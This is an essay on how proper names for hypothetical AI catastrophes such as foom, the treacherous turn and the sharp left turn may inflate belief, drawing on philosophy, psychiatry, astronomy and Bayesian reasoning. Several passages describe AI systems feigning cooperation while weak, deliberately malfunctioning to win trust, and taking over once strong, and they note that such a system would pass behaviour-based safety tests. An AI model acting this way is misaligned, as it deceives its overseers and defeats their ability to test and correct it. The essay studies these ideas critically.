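# Reification and the Naming of Hypothetical AI Catastrophes

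## The names, the critique and what it claims

Reification means treating an abstraction or a hypothesis as if it were a thing already known to exist. People reify all the time ("the market is nervous today"), mostly without harm. In a less ordinary case, writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have given proper names to several catastrophes that had not happened. The best known are "foom", "the treacherous turn" and "the sharp left turn". Here, a *named scenario* means a hypothesized event or failure that nobody had observed when it received its proper name.

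Such names are convenient because two words can stand for an argument that takes several pages. Critics argue that a name also makes the event feel like an established phenomenon, and so raises belief in it without new evidence.

### Three names

Foom is a very fast rise in an AI system's abilities. The system improves its own design, uses the better design to make further improvements, and ends up far more capable than anything else, people included. The word caught on through an online debate in late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson, who doubted that this would happen, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought it likely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). It is uncertain who coined the word. A commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *Anti FOOM stop trying to make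 your cute pet name the thing*, traced it to a Hanson post of 19 November 2008 (the book prints 10 November) and was not sure that Yudkowsky had invented it. Hanson wrote that post, "AI Go Foom", to restate Yudkowsky's argument before answering it, so the earliest use anyone in the thread found comes from Hanson, the sceptic. Yudkowsky put the phrase in quotation marks when he set out his own position on 1 December.

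In a treacherous turn, an AI system cooperates with people while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The passage, reprinted on a university website as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes an imagined history. Driverless trucks and military drones cause accidents, better software makes them safer, and everyone concludes that a smarter AI is a safer AI. Researchers then test a much smarter system in a closed environment, find it cooperative and release it, with disastrous results for humanity. Bostrom writes, "We may call the phenomenon the treacherous turn," but the passage's only example of the phenomenon is this imagined one.

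The sharp left turn is a hypothesized point at which an AI system's abilities start to carry over to many new fields while its alignment, meaning its tendency to pursue the goals its developers intended, does not. Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the term in 2022 in *A central AI alignment problem*. He compares it to human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that spread people's genes, such as hunger and sexual desire. General reasoning later let people fly to the moon, but it also let them invent condoms, which satisfy sexual desire without spreading genes. Writers still dispute what the term covers and whether the prediction is right; *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* sets out the opposite case, that alignment carries over further than abilities do.

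The sharp left turn and the treacherous turn are easy to mix up. *Treacherous Turn*, a reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of this discussion, separates them with a toy example. An AI suddenly goes from narrow to general competence, which breaks assumptions that kept it safe (a sharp left turn). Later it becomes smart enough to take over the world, and does so (a treacherous turn). Nobody had seen either event, or a foom, when these writers named them.

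### The critique

In its strongest form, the critique describes a process. A writer thinks up a way that AI could go wrong and names it. Other writers use the name as shorthand and leave out the conditions the first writer attached. Newcomers learn the name before the argument. Most named things they know of, such as El Niño or the Black Death, were discovered, so they assume this one was too. After many encounters with the name, the scenario feels like background knowledge, and people who would once have called it improbable now call it likely, though nobody observed anything at any point in the process. Experts have no special protection, because they see the names more often than anyone else.

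Even if all of this were true, it would not show that foom will never happen. The critique is about why people believe what they do about AI catastrophe, and a true belief can have a bad cause. It would not make the arguments for or against catastrophe any stronger or weaker.

Winter storm names illustrate the idea. In 2012 The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, began naming winter storms after figures from Roman history and mythology, with help from a high-school Latin class but no support from any official weather agency. Maiers (2014), in *Winter Storm Pax and the Power of Names*, contrasted two forecasts of the same evening: "They are calling for 2 inches of snow tonight" and "Winter Storm Kronos is coming tonight!" She argued that a name leads people to perceive a weather pattern as something with a life of its own. They close schools, treat roads and stock up on groceries, so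 some of a storm's effects occur whether or not it snows. She attributed this to people sorting what they encounter into categories that carry expectations. People put a named snowfall in the same category as hurricanes, but hurricanes have to meet criteria such as dangerous wind speeds, and there appeared to be no set criteria for the winter storms.

Maiers offered no measurements, and she also raised the opposite possibility, that people who come to see the names as media hype may learn to ignore them, and then ignore a deadly hurricane too. Some people who worry about AI have a similar fear about "foom", which the title of the Effective Altruism Forum thread calls a "cute pet name". One commenter there replied that people took "Brexit" and "junk bonds" seriously enough. A name might therefore lower belief or leave it unchanged, so the critique needs evidence that names affect belief and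 in which direction.

The critique is more serious for the AI names than for the storm names because the AI predictions take longer to check. Forecasters name a storm that is already forming, and by the next evening everybody knows how much snow fell. The sharp left turn won't be checked that soon. Soares concedes that most of the early evidence he expects about it has already come in, so people who doubt it now are likely to keep doubting it until it is too late, which he calls an inconvenient property of his model. If a name has pushed someone's belief too high, ordinary experience will therefore be slow to bring it down.

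The critique runs together several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

- (a) A name makes the event seem to be one definite kind of thing with one cause.
- (b) A name spreads and becomes familiar, and familiarity feels like truth.
- (c) These effects raise people's credence that the event will happen.
- (d) The rise is unwarranted, and large enough to matter for beliefs about AI.

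### Credence, correlation and effect size

*Credence* is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a person gives to a claim. Someone who thinks 20 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it snows tomorrow has a credence of 0.2 that it will snow. A *label effect* is a change in judgment that comes from adding a name while the description stays the same. The critique predicts a label effect on credence.

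*Correlation* measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to +1. Suppose four people have read one, two, three and four essays about foom, and their credences that it will happen are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. The correlation is about 0.73, so those who read more tend to hold higher credences. This does not show that the essays raised anyone's credence, because people who already expect foom have more reason to read about it.

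An experimenter can get around this by randomly assigning half the participants to read a description with the name and half to read the same description without it. *Effect size* (d) is the difference between the two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores, which is roughly how far a typical person is from the average. If readers without the name have an average credence of 0.20, readers with it average 0.23, and the spread is 0.15, then d = 0.03 / 0.15 = 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call small. The value of d depends heavily on how much people already disagree. If the spread were only 0.02, a rise from 0.20 to 0.21 would give d = 0.5, conventionally a medium effect, though hardly anyone's opinion of AI would be different. Judging whether names matter therefore requires both d and the change in credence.

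### What would count for and against each claim

Claim (a), that a name makes an event look like one definite thing with one cause, gains support if people use one name for substantially different scenarios without noticing. "Foom" may be such a name. On 1 December 2008 Yudkowsky gave its timescale as weeks or hours. Ten days later he wrote that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years, and he described both a "default case", in which the AI's values are bad, and a "desired case", in which careful builders have made sure they are good. The word then meant a jump in ability that might end well. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a later critique, defines foom as a jump that takes days or hours and ends with the AI dismantling humanity. Recursive self-improvement, the process that is supposed to drive a foom, also has more than one definition. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*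 (2026) collects several, including Yudkowsky's from 2007, which covers an AI designed to understand and modify itself, and Steve Omohundro's from the same year, which comes from a discussion he thought applied to all AIs.

Claim (a) would be weaker if writers kept such variants apart, as Bostrom did in the passage that introduced his term. He warned readers not to interpret his model too narrowly and described different routes to the same end. An AI might malfunction on purpose, expecting that its makers would shut it down, draw the wrong lesson and put more trust in a successor with similar goals. Or an AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy might please him in ordinary ways for years, until it became intelligent enough to see that putting electrodes in his brain would achieve that goal more effectively.

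The event might also be one thing with one cause, in which case the name is no mistake. Soares argues for this on the grounds that many different training tasks teach an AI the same general lessons about thinking well, while nothing of comparable strength pulls its goals towards what people want. Studies of language cannot settle whether he is right about AI, but texts and experiments can show whether people assume a single cause merely because there is a single name.

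Claim (b) holds only if the name has spread further than a plain description would have and people mistake the resulting familiarity for truth. Counts of the name's use over time can show the first. Psychologists study the second as the *illusory truth effect*, in which people tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before. The effect may not extend to the AI names, since "foom" is not a statement. Writing that foom is a fantasy repeats the word as much as writing that foom is coming, and Hanson has probably made the word familiar to many people while arguing against the idea. A familiar name may also confuse people. On the discussion page for LessWrong's reference entry *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a reader who had skimmed several of the articles assumed that FOOM was an acronym and complained that everyone used it as if its meaning were common knowledge. Experiments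 that repeat a bare name, without any assertion that the thing will happen, would test this claim most directly.

The clearest test of claim (c), that credence rises, is a randomized comparison in which people read the same description with or without the name and then estimate its probability. A higher average with the name would support the claim, while an equal or lower one would count against it. Surveys of people who already know the names are weaker evidence, as the example of the four readers illustrates. Studies of what people do after hearing a name are also weaker, because someone may buy firewood for Winter Storm Kronos without thinking snow any more probable than before. The name may have made the storm vivid or given the family something to talk about. There is also informal reason to doubt the claim. In a 2010 post, Hanson parodied foom by inventing the "city-ularity", a runaway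 improvement in city design that leaves its inventors ruling the world. It has a catchy name and a chain of reasons, but presumably nobody's credence in it went up. If names do raise belief, they probably do so for stories that the audience already finds half plausible.

Claim (d) is that the rise is unwarranted and large. People who learn a name usually also learn something else, such as an argument or just a possibility they had overlooked, and that may justify raising their credence. The rise is unwarranted only to the extent that the name increases credence while the reasons stay fixed, and probability theory is the tool for separating this part from the justified part.

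The doubters' alternatives have names too. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected to the treacherous turn in 2016, arguing that a system with limited resources would find it easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because a web of lies soon gets complicated. According to LessWrong, people now sometimes call his alternative the "sordid stumble". Credences in mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 1, so if both names inflate belief, the net effect depends on which one people hear more often.

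A shift in credence from 0.10 to 0.12 would barely change most people's view of AI, while a shift from 0.10 to 0.30 would triple the expected harm. The shift would also have to last beyond a laboratory session and appear in people who know the arguments and have been familiar with the names for years. Surveys of AI experts can measure their credences and test whether the wording of a question changes them. They are much less able to show how respondents arrived at those credences, or what the credences would have been if Bostrom had told his story without naming the phenomenon.

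## What philosophers mean by reification

Philosophers and psychologists have long made complaints like the one about "foom". They have made them about matter, sexual energy, mental illness and maps of the world, and they have not all had the same mistake in mind. Sometimes the named thing doesn't exist. Sometimes it exists but differs from what people suppose, or people use the name in a way that stops them from finding out. Each mistake leaves different evidence, so a critic has to know which one to look for.

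### Mill and Whitehead

The sentence that critics of reification quote most is the English philosopher John Stuart Mill's (1806–1873) complaint that people have always tended to believe that "whatever received a name must be an entity or being". In the continuation, printed on the quotation website Quotewise, Mill adds that when people could find no real entity to match the name, they did not conclude that there was none, but imagined something "peculiarly abstruse and mysterious". Mill describes two errors, inferring that a thing exists because it has a name, and keeping that belief after a search has failed. The second is easier to detect, because an observer can check whether a failed search lowers anyone's confidence.

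Mill also explained, in notes to his father's book *Analysis of the Phenomena of the Human Mind*, which he edited, how a name can create a belief. A man sees a sheet of white paper on a table and walks into another room. He no longer sees the paper, but the whole time he is away, he would see it again if he went back. Mill called such a standing fact a possibility of sensation. People need a word to distinguish these dependable possibilities from vague ones, and once they have it, "the different name comes to be considered as the name of a different thing". They end up believing in something behind the sights and touches, which they call matter.

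Mill defined matter as a permanent possibility of sensation and said that he believed in it in this sense. He did not conclude that the paper is an illusion. If he was right, the name added a belief, but this kind of reification harms nobody, because people act on the expectation that the paper will still be on the table, and that expectation was correct all along.

The mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead gave a related error its best-known name, the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness". In *Science and the Modern World*, Whitehead (1925) attacked a picture of nature in which each bit of matter sits at one place and time, and its location can be described without mentioning any other place or time. Griffin, in *Matter, Consciousness, and the Fallacy of Misplaced Concreteness*, explains the fallacy as taking an abstraction from a concrete reality to be the whole of that reality.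 Whitehead accepted the abstraction itself, and an entry on *simple location* places the error in denying that it is an abstraction.

An astronomer can treat a planet as a point and calculate its orbit very accurately, but would be wrong to conclude that planets have no size. One can detect misplaced concreteness by asking what an abstraction leaves out and looking for conclusions that depend on the omission. Unlike the error Mill described, this one can involve things that exist. A graph of AI ability against time leaves out chip factories, electricity supply and people's reactions, so anyone who infers from the graph alone that nothing could interrupt the rise has made the mistake Whitehead described, whether or not abilities are rising.

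### Intervening variables and hypothetical constructs

The psychologists MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) made the most useful distinction for judging names. They called a concept like electrical resistance an *intervening variable*, because saying that a wire has a certain resistance means only that a given voltage will drive a given current through it. They called a concept like the electron a *hypothetical construct*, because a physicist who talks about electrons is also claiming that an entity exists which nobody observes directly. They borrowed the term "surplus meaning" for what a hypothetical construct asserts beyond the observations.

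Their main example comes from Clark Hull, who studied how rewards strengthen habits. Hull calculated a quantity called habit strength as

habit strength = M(1 − e^(−kw)) × e^(−jt) × e^(−ut′) × (1 − e^(−iN)),

where w is the amount of reward, t the delay before it, t′ the time gap between the stimulus and the response, and N the number of rewarded trials. The other letters are constants. MacCorquodale and Meehl gave the last bracket a name of its own, "cumulative reinforcement", and imagined a critic asking whether it really exists. The critic can only be asking whether the formula fits the data, because the name marks off a piece of algebra and nothing more. There are 15 ways of grouping the four factors, each with its own set of names, and all 15 make the same predictions. But suppose that Hull also means some state of the animal's nervous system when he speaks of habit strength. Then the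 formula could fit every rat perfectly and his theory could still be false.

A concept is hypothetical, rather than an intervening variable, if stating it takes words that one can't translate into observations, or if the statement could be false even though every observed law held. For example, if a gas consists of tiny elastic particles, one can derive the law that its pressure times its volume stays constant at a fixed temperature, but one can't derive the particles from the law. They also thought that one can work out the size of an intervening variable by regrouping terms in the observed laws, but were less sure of this test.

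Some of MacCorquodale and Meehl's colleagues used "hypothetical" as an insult. They replied that rejecting constructs for being hypothetical would throw out a large and useful part of modern science. They asked instead that a hypothetical construct exist in the same ordinary sense as Singapore, and that it fit what neighbouring sciences already know.

MacCorquodale and Meehl objected to concepts that change type without notice, such as libido. A psychoanalyst may introduce the word harmlessly as a general term for a person's sexual needs. Later the libido flows, builds up behind a dam, turns into anxiety and returns to earlier channels, and the analyst uses these movements to explain puzzling behaviour. Nobody stated that libido had the properties of a fluid, and the nervous system contains no pipes to carry one. MacCorquodale and Meehl conceded that some undiscovered feature of nerves might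 behave this way, so their rejection was tentative. One can catch this error by listing the properties that explanations using the name rely on, then checking whether anyone has stated and defended them.

"Foom", "the treacherous turn" and "the sharp left turn" were openly introduced as hypothetical constructs, so the objection to libido does not apply to them. It would apply to a writer who used "treacherous turn" for any AI system that behaves better in testing than in use, which people can observe, and then explained a particular case by saying that the system had been waiting for its chance. The claim that the system was waiting adds surplus meaning and needs its own evidence.

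### Psychiatric diagnoses

*The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders* (Hyman, 2010) examines reification in psychiatry, where it affects patients, and focuses on the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook. Steven Hyman directed the National Institute of Mental Health, the main American funder of research on mental illness, from 1996 to 2001. The DSM's third edition, in 1980, introduced checklists so that two psychiatrists who saw the same patient would reach the same diagnosis.

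The checklists made diagnoses more consistent. In the 1970s schizophrenia looked about twice as common in the United States as in Britain, because American psychiatrists counted short episodes that their British colleagues did not. The difference vanished once the Americans had to see six months of continuous illness before making the diagnosis. But doctors can agree on a diagnosis even when their patients don't all have the same disease. In Hyman's account, the error is to treat a useful category as a natural kind, a division that exists in nature regardless of who is looking.

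He gives several signs of it. Some boundaries are arbitrary. The DSM requires six months of symptoms for a diagnosis of schizophrenia and its international equivalent requires one, and nobody had evidence for choosing six. Major depression requires five symptoms out of nine, so two patients with that diagnosis may share only one symptom. When researchers applied both manuals to the same people, the diagnoses matched in 83% of cases for depressive episodes, 64% for obsessive-compulsive disorder and 35% for post-traumatic stress disorder, although both manuals were meant to pick out the same patients. If disorders were separate kinds, we would also expect few people to fall between them, or between illness and health. For many diagnoses there is no such gap, and patients often qualify for several related diagnoses at once.

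Genetic evidence supports the same point. Researchers found a rearranged chromosome that seemed to go with schizophrenia in a Scottish family, and they named two genes at the site Disrupted in Schizophrenia 1 and 2. Relatives with recurrent major depression carried the same rearrangement. Researchers have since linked variants of the first gene to bipolar disorder and autism too, so its name is misleading.

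Hyman does not think the diagnoses are empty. Similar clusters of symptoms appear in different countries and centuries, and siblings of people with schizophrenia have about a 9% risk of developing it, compared with 1% in the general population. "Schizophrenia" refers to something, though probably not to a single disease with clear boundaries.

The part of Hyman's account most relevant to AI is his report that most researchers, when they were not busy with a project, understood that the categories were provisional. Grant reviewers and journal editors almost always required them anyway. Schizophrenia damages working memory, which badly disables patients, but because this was not among the DSM's criteria, the American drug regulator accepted it as a target for new medicines only after a series of special meetings. The manual's warnings against misuse protected hardly anyone, in Hyman's view.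 So a community can reify a category in practice while its members deny it in conversation, and a writer's remark that a scenario is "only hypothetical" does not settle whether readers treat it that way. The comparison is limited because Hyman is describing his own experience, without measurements, and because funding rules and drug regulation kept the psychiatric categories in place, while nothing comparable enforces the use of "foom".

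### Forgetting what an abstraction is for

The philosopher Rasmus Grønfeldt Winther tries to describe what such cases have in common in *James and Dewey on Abstraction* (2014). He draws on the American pragmatists William James and John Dewey, who thought that people cannot reason without abstractions. Winther argues that abstraction becomes "pernicious reification" when people forget what an abstraction was for, how it arose, or the level of analysis at which it applies. They then apply it everywhere, treat it as the only correct description, or mistake it for a thing.

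James objected to treating a thing as "nothing but" what one label says about it. It may be accurate to call a man a murderer, but it is a mistake to reason as if he were nothing else, when he may also be a loving father and an expert carpenter. Dewey's example was a child who reaches for a candle flame and gets burnt. Psychologists divided this into a stimulus, the sight of the flame, and a response, the movement of the hand. The division is useful to psychologists, but for the child, looking and reaching are parts of one continuous act. Dewey thought his colleagues had mistaken the parts in their description for pieces that existed separately beforehand.

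Winther recommends two ways of detecting the error. One is to identify the choices that went into an abstraction, which he calls assumption archaeology. The other is to compare rival abstractions, which *Cutting the Cord* (Winther 2019) illustrates with maps. A Roman road map puts Rome in the middle and distorts the known world to fit. In about 1615 Felipe Guaman Poma de Ayala, an indigenous chronicler in colonial Peru, drew a map of the Americas with the Inca city of Cuzco at its centre, and wrote of a world with four centres. Seeing both maps makes it clear that the mapmaker chooses the centre. Similarly, reading about the treacherous turn alongside Goertzel's "sordid stumble" should make it harder to mistake either for a discovery, though this is a guess that would need testing.

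Winther also records two points against the critique. James noticed that people also tend to make the opposite error, supposing that something doesn't exist because they have no name for it. A danger without a name may therefore seem less real than it is, and naming it may correct people's beliefs. Charles Peirce, another early pragmatist, thought that turning a quality into an object of thought was more often a virtue than a vice, particularly in mathematics, where people routinely do it with numbers.

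### Neptune and Vulcan

A *descriptive name* is a name that someone introduces for whatever fits a description, before anyone has found such a thing. Suppose a detective calls an unknown burglar "Raffles", meaning whoever broke into the bank last night. She can use the name sensibly without knowing anything else about him. If the bank manager faked the break-in, the name refers to nobody, but she will have used it in the same way. In a passage that Laycock (2017) reprints in *John Stuart Mill*, Mill similarly argues that a premise about dragons can be acceptable as part of the definition of a dragon but false as a statement of fact. Likewise, defining "foom" does not commit anyone to the claim that a foom will happen.

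The standard pair of cases comes from the work of the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier. In the 1840s the planet Uranus was straying from its calculated path. Le Verrier worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this, and on 23 September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin Observatory, found Neptune within about one degree of that place. In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point in its orbit closest to the Sun was shifting about 38 seconds of arc per century (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's theory allowed. He proposed that unseen matter, either a planet or a ring of small bodies, lay inside Mercury's orbit. Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer, then wrote to say that he had seen a black dot cross the Sun on 26 March 1859. Le Verrier questioned him in person, believed him, and in January 1860 announced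 the discovery of a new planet, which became known as Vulcan.

Many astronomers took Vulcan seriously, with reason. The anomaly was real, and later measurements raised it to 43 seconds of arc. Le Verrier had explained a similar anomaly in the same way thirteen years earlier and been right. Other observers also reported dots. During the solar eclipse of July 1878, two American astronomers, James Craig Watson and Lewis Swift, reported seeing unknown objects near the Sun.

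There was also evidence against Vulcan's existence. Emmanuel Liais had been watching the Sun from Brazil at the time of Lescarbault's sighting and had seen nothing. Le Verrier predicted that Vulcan might cross the Sun in March 1877, but observers saw nothing. The astronomer Christian Peters argued that Watson had seen two familiar stars. Eclipse photographs taken early in the twentieth century showed no such planet. In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, accounted for the extra 43 seconds without Vulcan.

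Le Verrier predicted both Neptune and Vulcan, and only Neptune turned out to exist, but the pair can't show what a name does to belief in something nobody claims to have seen. Astronomers named Neptune only after Galle had found it, and the name "Vulcan" caught on after Lescarbault reported seeing that planet. The philosopher Saul Kripke, who made Neptune a well-known example in his 1970 lectures, was careful to say "if" Le Verrier named the planet before anyone saw it.

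The case of Vulcan shows that a name is little evidence that something exists. Vulcan had a name, a calculated orbit of just under 20 days and a discoverer whom the French state decorated with the Legion of Honour, but there was no such planet. Neptune would have been just as real without a name. Anyone with a description can coin a name, whether or not anything fits the description, so the fact that a scenario has a name should not change anybody's credence in it. Most of the astronomers who believed in Vulcan gave up on it before Einstein, as the failed searches added up. They had believed in it for much better reasons than its name, so their mistake was not the one Mill complained of.

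The name "Vulcan" may have misled people because it stood both for the dot that Lescarbault saw and for whatever was disturbing Mercury. Le Verrier calculated from the size of the dot that such a planet would have only about one-seventeenth of Mercury's mass, far too little to cause the anomaly, and he realised that there would have to be more bodies like it. Someone who spoke simply of Vulcan could miss that the dot, even if it was a planet, didn't explain the anomaly by itself. Neptune raised a milder version of the same problem. Its orbit turned out to be a good deal smaller than the one Le Verrier had calculated, but everybody accepted that it was the planet he meant, because it was the one disturbing Uranus. It is harder to say whether it would count as a foom if an AI system's abilities rose quickly for a year and then stopped.

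### Can anyone reify a forecast?

Believers in Vulcan thought that it already existed, but nobody who worries about foom thinks that one has already happened. They usually claim that if an AI system became able to improve its own design, its abilities would then rise very fast. This conditional claim can be true even if no AI system ever meets the condition. A defender of the names can therefore say that nobody could mistake a foom for an existing thing, since everyone agrees that it lies in the future. People can also name a future event without being confused, as astronomers do when they write about the total solar eclipse of 2 August 2027.

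Still, people can make a closely related mistake by dropping the condition. It is natural to ask when "the sharp left turn" will come, but the question assumes that it will. Someone who gives the condition a credence of 0.3, and the outcome a credence of 0.5 if the condition holds, should give 0.15 to both happening. If she forgets the condition, she will use 0.5 instead. The name does not force her to forget the condition, but it does not mention it.

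People can also reify the mechanism behind a forecast. The eclipse forecast rests on the present orbits of the Earth and the Moon. Soares's forecast rests on his view that training already shapes AI systems' abilities more strongly than their goals. That is a claim about the present, like a claim about a trait or a planet. A writer could come to treat the claimed mechanism as an established force, as psychoanalysts did with libido. The claim is also the part of the forecast that researchers can test now.

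Reification is harder to catch in a forecast than in a claim about a planet. Each failed search for Vulcan counted against its existence, but an uneventful year counts against a forecast only if somebody has said that the event, or some early sign of it, was likely by then. Otherwise, believers can always answer "not yet", which protects the belief in the way that Mill's "abstruse and mysterious" did. They may also be right, since an event thirty years away will not happen in the next five.

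### A criterion for harmful reification

Scientists often name hypotheses, and the practice works. Wolfgang Pauli proposed an unseen particle in 1930 to account for energy that seemed to go missing in radioactive decay. Physicists were calling it the neutrino within a few years, and Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it in 1956. For the two decades in between, the neutrino, like Vulcan before it, had a name but had not been detected. The name let physicists discuss concisely what the particle would do and how an experiment might detect it. A rule against naming things before they are found would have made that work harder without preventing any errors. Naming becomes a problem when people use the name as a substitute for testing, as when psychoanalysts cited the libido's movements to explain behaviour without checking whether those movements occurred.

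This suggests that reification is harmful when people use a name to reach a conclusion that does not follow from the evidence and the full description, including its conditions. Readers can test this by replacing the name with the full description and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

If "libido" means a person's sexual needs, an explanation in which libido builds up behind a dam fails, because needs are not a fluid. The criterion also detects reification when everyone professes to know better. Drug companies test antidepressants on patients who have major depression and no other diagnosis. Someone who concludes that the drugs will work equally well for "depression" is relying on the name, and Hyman notes that large trials with more typical patients found weaker results in the many who also had symptoms such as anxiety. Mill's example of the sheet of paper passes the test, since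 replacing "matter" with "possibility of sensation" changes no expectation about the table. The search for Vulcan mostly passes too, because the astronomers' reasons can be stated in full without the name. Those reasons still justified looking, although passing the test does not make a belief true.

The term "treacherous turn" can appear in both valid and invalid arguments about AI. One claim is that a treacherous turn would defeat any safety test that relies on catching an AI system misbehaving while it is weak. Spelled out without the term, this means that a system that behaved well until it was strong would pass a test that looks only at its behaviour while weak, which is true. Now suppose someone argues that a new system is probably dangerous because it has passed all its safety tests, which is what happens before a treacherous turn. Spelled out, the argument is that a system planning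 to strike later would have passed these tests, and this one did. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a system with no such plan would also have passed.

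## When a name should change a probability

A passed safety test can't distinguish a harmless AI system from one that is planning to strike later. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, puts this kind of reasoning into numbers, and it applies in the same way to the fact that a scenario has a name.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

The *odds* of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 5% gives odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or 1 to 19. The probability is the first number in the odds divided by the sum of the two, here 1 / (1 + 19).

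The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule in odds form is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) considers "J. Doe", an American picked at random from the 275 million alive on 1 January 2000. About 2.4 million of them died that year, so the odds that Doe was one of them are about 1 to 114. Suppose we learn that Doe was at least 75. Among those who died, 57% were that old, compared with 5.6% of those who survived. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 10, which raises the odds to about 1 to 11 and the probability from 0.9% to 8%.

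Evidence raises the probability of a claim only if the evidence is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. If it is equally probable either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, however striking the evidence is.

### When a name is evidence

The case of Vulcan showed that names are weak evidence, but weak evidence can still be useful. The strength of a name as evidence depends on how much more likely somebody would be to name a scenario if it were going to happen than if it were not.

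If namers are selective, the two probabilities can differ greatly. Imagine a weather office that names 80% of the storms that turn out to be dangerous and 10% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is 8, so someone who gave a coming storm a 5% chance of being dangerous should raise that to about 30% on learning that it has a name. Seville has a rule of this kind and names heat waves according to how severe forecasters expect them to be. Maiers found no set criteria for The Weather Channel's winter storm names, so viewers couldn't tell whether the ratio was above 1, or by how much.

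In the weather office's case, the name is useful because it stands in for information that the public hasn't seen. A meteorologist who already knows the office's forecast and naming threshold learns nothing more from the name. Likewise, someone who understands Soares's argument for a sharp left turn has no reason to become more confident because the argument has a title.

No official body approves names for hypothetical AI catastrophes. Bostrom needed nobody's permission to write about a "treacherous turn", and Hanson could invent the "city-ularity" as a joke. When anyone can coin a name, its existence has a likelihood ratio very close to 1, so it should barely change the probability of the event it describes.

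Some selection may happen after a scenario is named, because people drop terms that turn out to be useless. Suppose, for illustration, that experts would still be using a term ten years later for 60% of the scenarios that are real dangers and for 50% of those that are not. The term's survival would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 in favor of the danger being real. The ratio could be higher in a field where observations regularly eliminate bad ideas, as failed searches did with Vulcan. It is probably low for AI catastrophes, since an expert may keep using "foom" because it is useful for arguing against foom. The ratio could fall below 1 if writers prefer to name dramatic scenarios and dramatic scenarios are less likely than dull ones.

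### Ten hearings of one name

If a reader gives a scenario a 5% probability, and the existence of its name has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, her odds rise from 1:19 to 1.2:19 and her probability rises to about 5.9%. Both starting numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured either for a real AI scenario. The increase is a sensible response to weak evidence, and it would hardly change her view of AI.

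Suppose she then meets the name in nine more places and treats each one as fresh evidence of the same strength. She has now multiplied her odds by 1.2 ten times, or by about 6.2 in total, and her credence is about 25%. After twenty hearings it would be about 67%, though she would have learned nothing more about AI since the first.

She wrongly treats the hearings as independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that we can multiply likelihoods this way when the pieces of evidence are probabilistically independent, given the hypothesis. Readings from thermometers in ten gardens come close to this, but ten copies of the same newspaper don't, because once we have read the temperature in one copy, we know the temperature printed in the others. If all ten writers took the term from Bostrom and would have repeated it whether or not he was right, the last nine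 hearings have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the reader should stay at 5.9%.

Real cases usually lie in between, because some of the writers will have thought about the argument before repeating the name. If each later hearing had a likelihood ratio of 1.02, all ten hearings would raise her probability to about 7%. If ten researchers had reached the same conclusion from separate experiments, it would be wrong to count them only once. How much she should update depends on how each speaker came to use the name, which she can't tell from the name alone.

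A person who becomes very slightly more confident at each encounter, without asking where the speaker got the idea, ends up about as confident as if they had multiplied by 1.2 each time, though nobody does that calculation deliberately. Only experiments can show whether people gain confidence this way.

### Possibilities a person had not considered

Bayes' rule requires a prior credence. Someone who has never imagined that an AI system might fake cooperation has no credence in a treacherous turn, not even a very low one. When she reads about it, she starts to consider a new possibility. Philosophers call this *awareness growth*, and it can justify a change of mind even though she has learned nothing new about what any AI system has done.

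Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, give the example of Columbus, who presumably considered that he might drown, turn back or reach India, but could not have considered that he might discover a new continent. They propose that when people learn of a new possibility, they should lower the probabilities of the old ones so that the ratios between them stay the same. Suppose a reader gives 60% to AI turning out well, 30% to its doing limited harm and 10% to a catastrophe that people cause by misusing it. If she then learns about the treacherous turn and gives it 5%, the other figures shrink to 57%, 28.5% and 9.5%, which are still in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. Her total probability of a catastrophe rises from 10% to 14.5%.

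She could also have given the treacherous turn 20%, which would make her total 28%. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not predict the probability of the new event, so it allows her credence to rise but can't show that a rise of any particular size was right.

Even the part about ratios is disputed. Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, retells a counterexample by the philosopher Anna Mahtani to one version of the rule. You are staying with Bob, who rents his flat, and hear somebody singing in the shower. You think Bob and his landlord are equally likely, so you give 1/2 to "Bob" and 1/2 to "a tenant". Then it occurs to you that Bob may have a flatmate, who would also be a tenant. If the ratio between "Bob" and "a tenant" had to stay at 1 to 1, you could give the flatmate no probability at all, which is absurd. The same applies to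 the reader in the AI example. While misuse was the only catastrophe she could think of, "misuse" and "catastrophe" had the same probability. Now that she has thought of another, "catastrophe" should have the higher probability.

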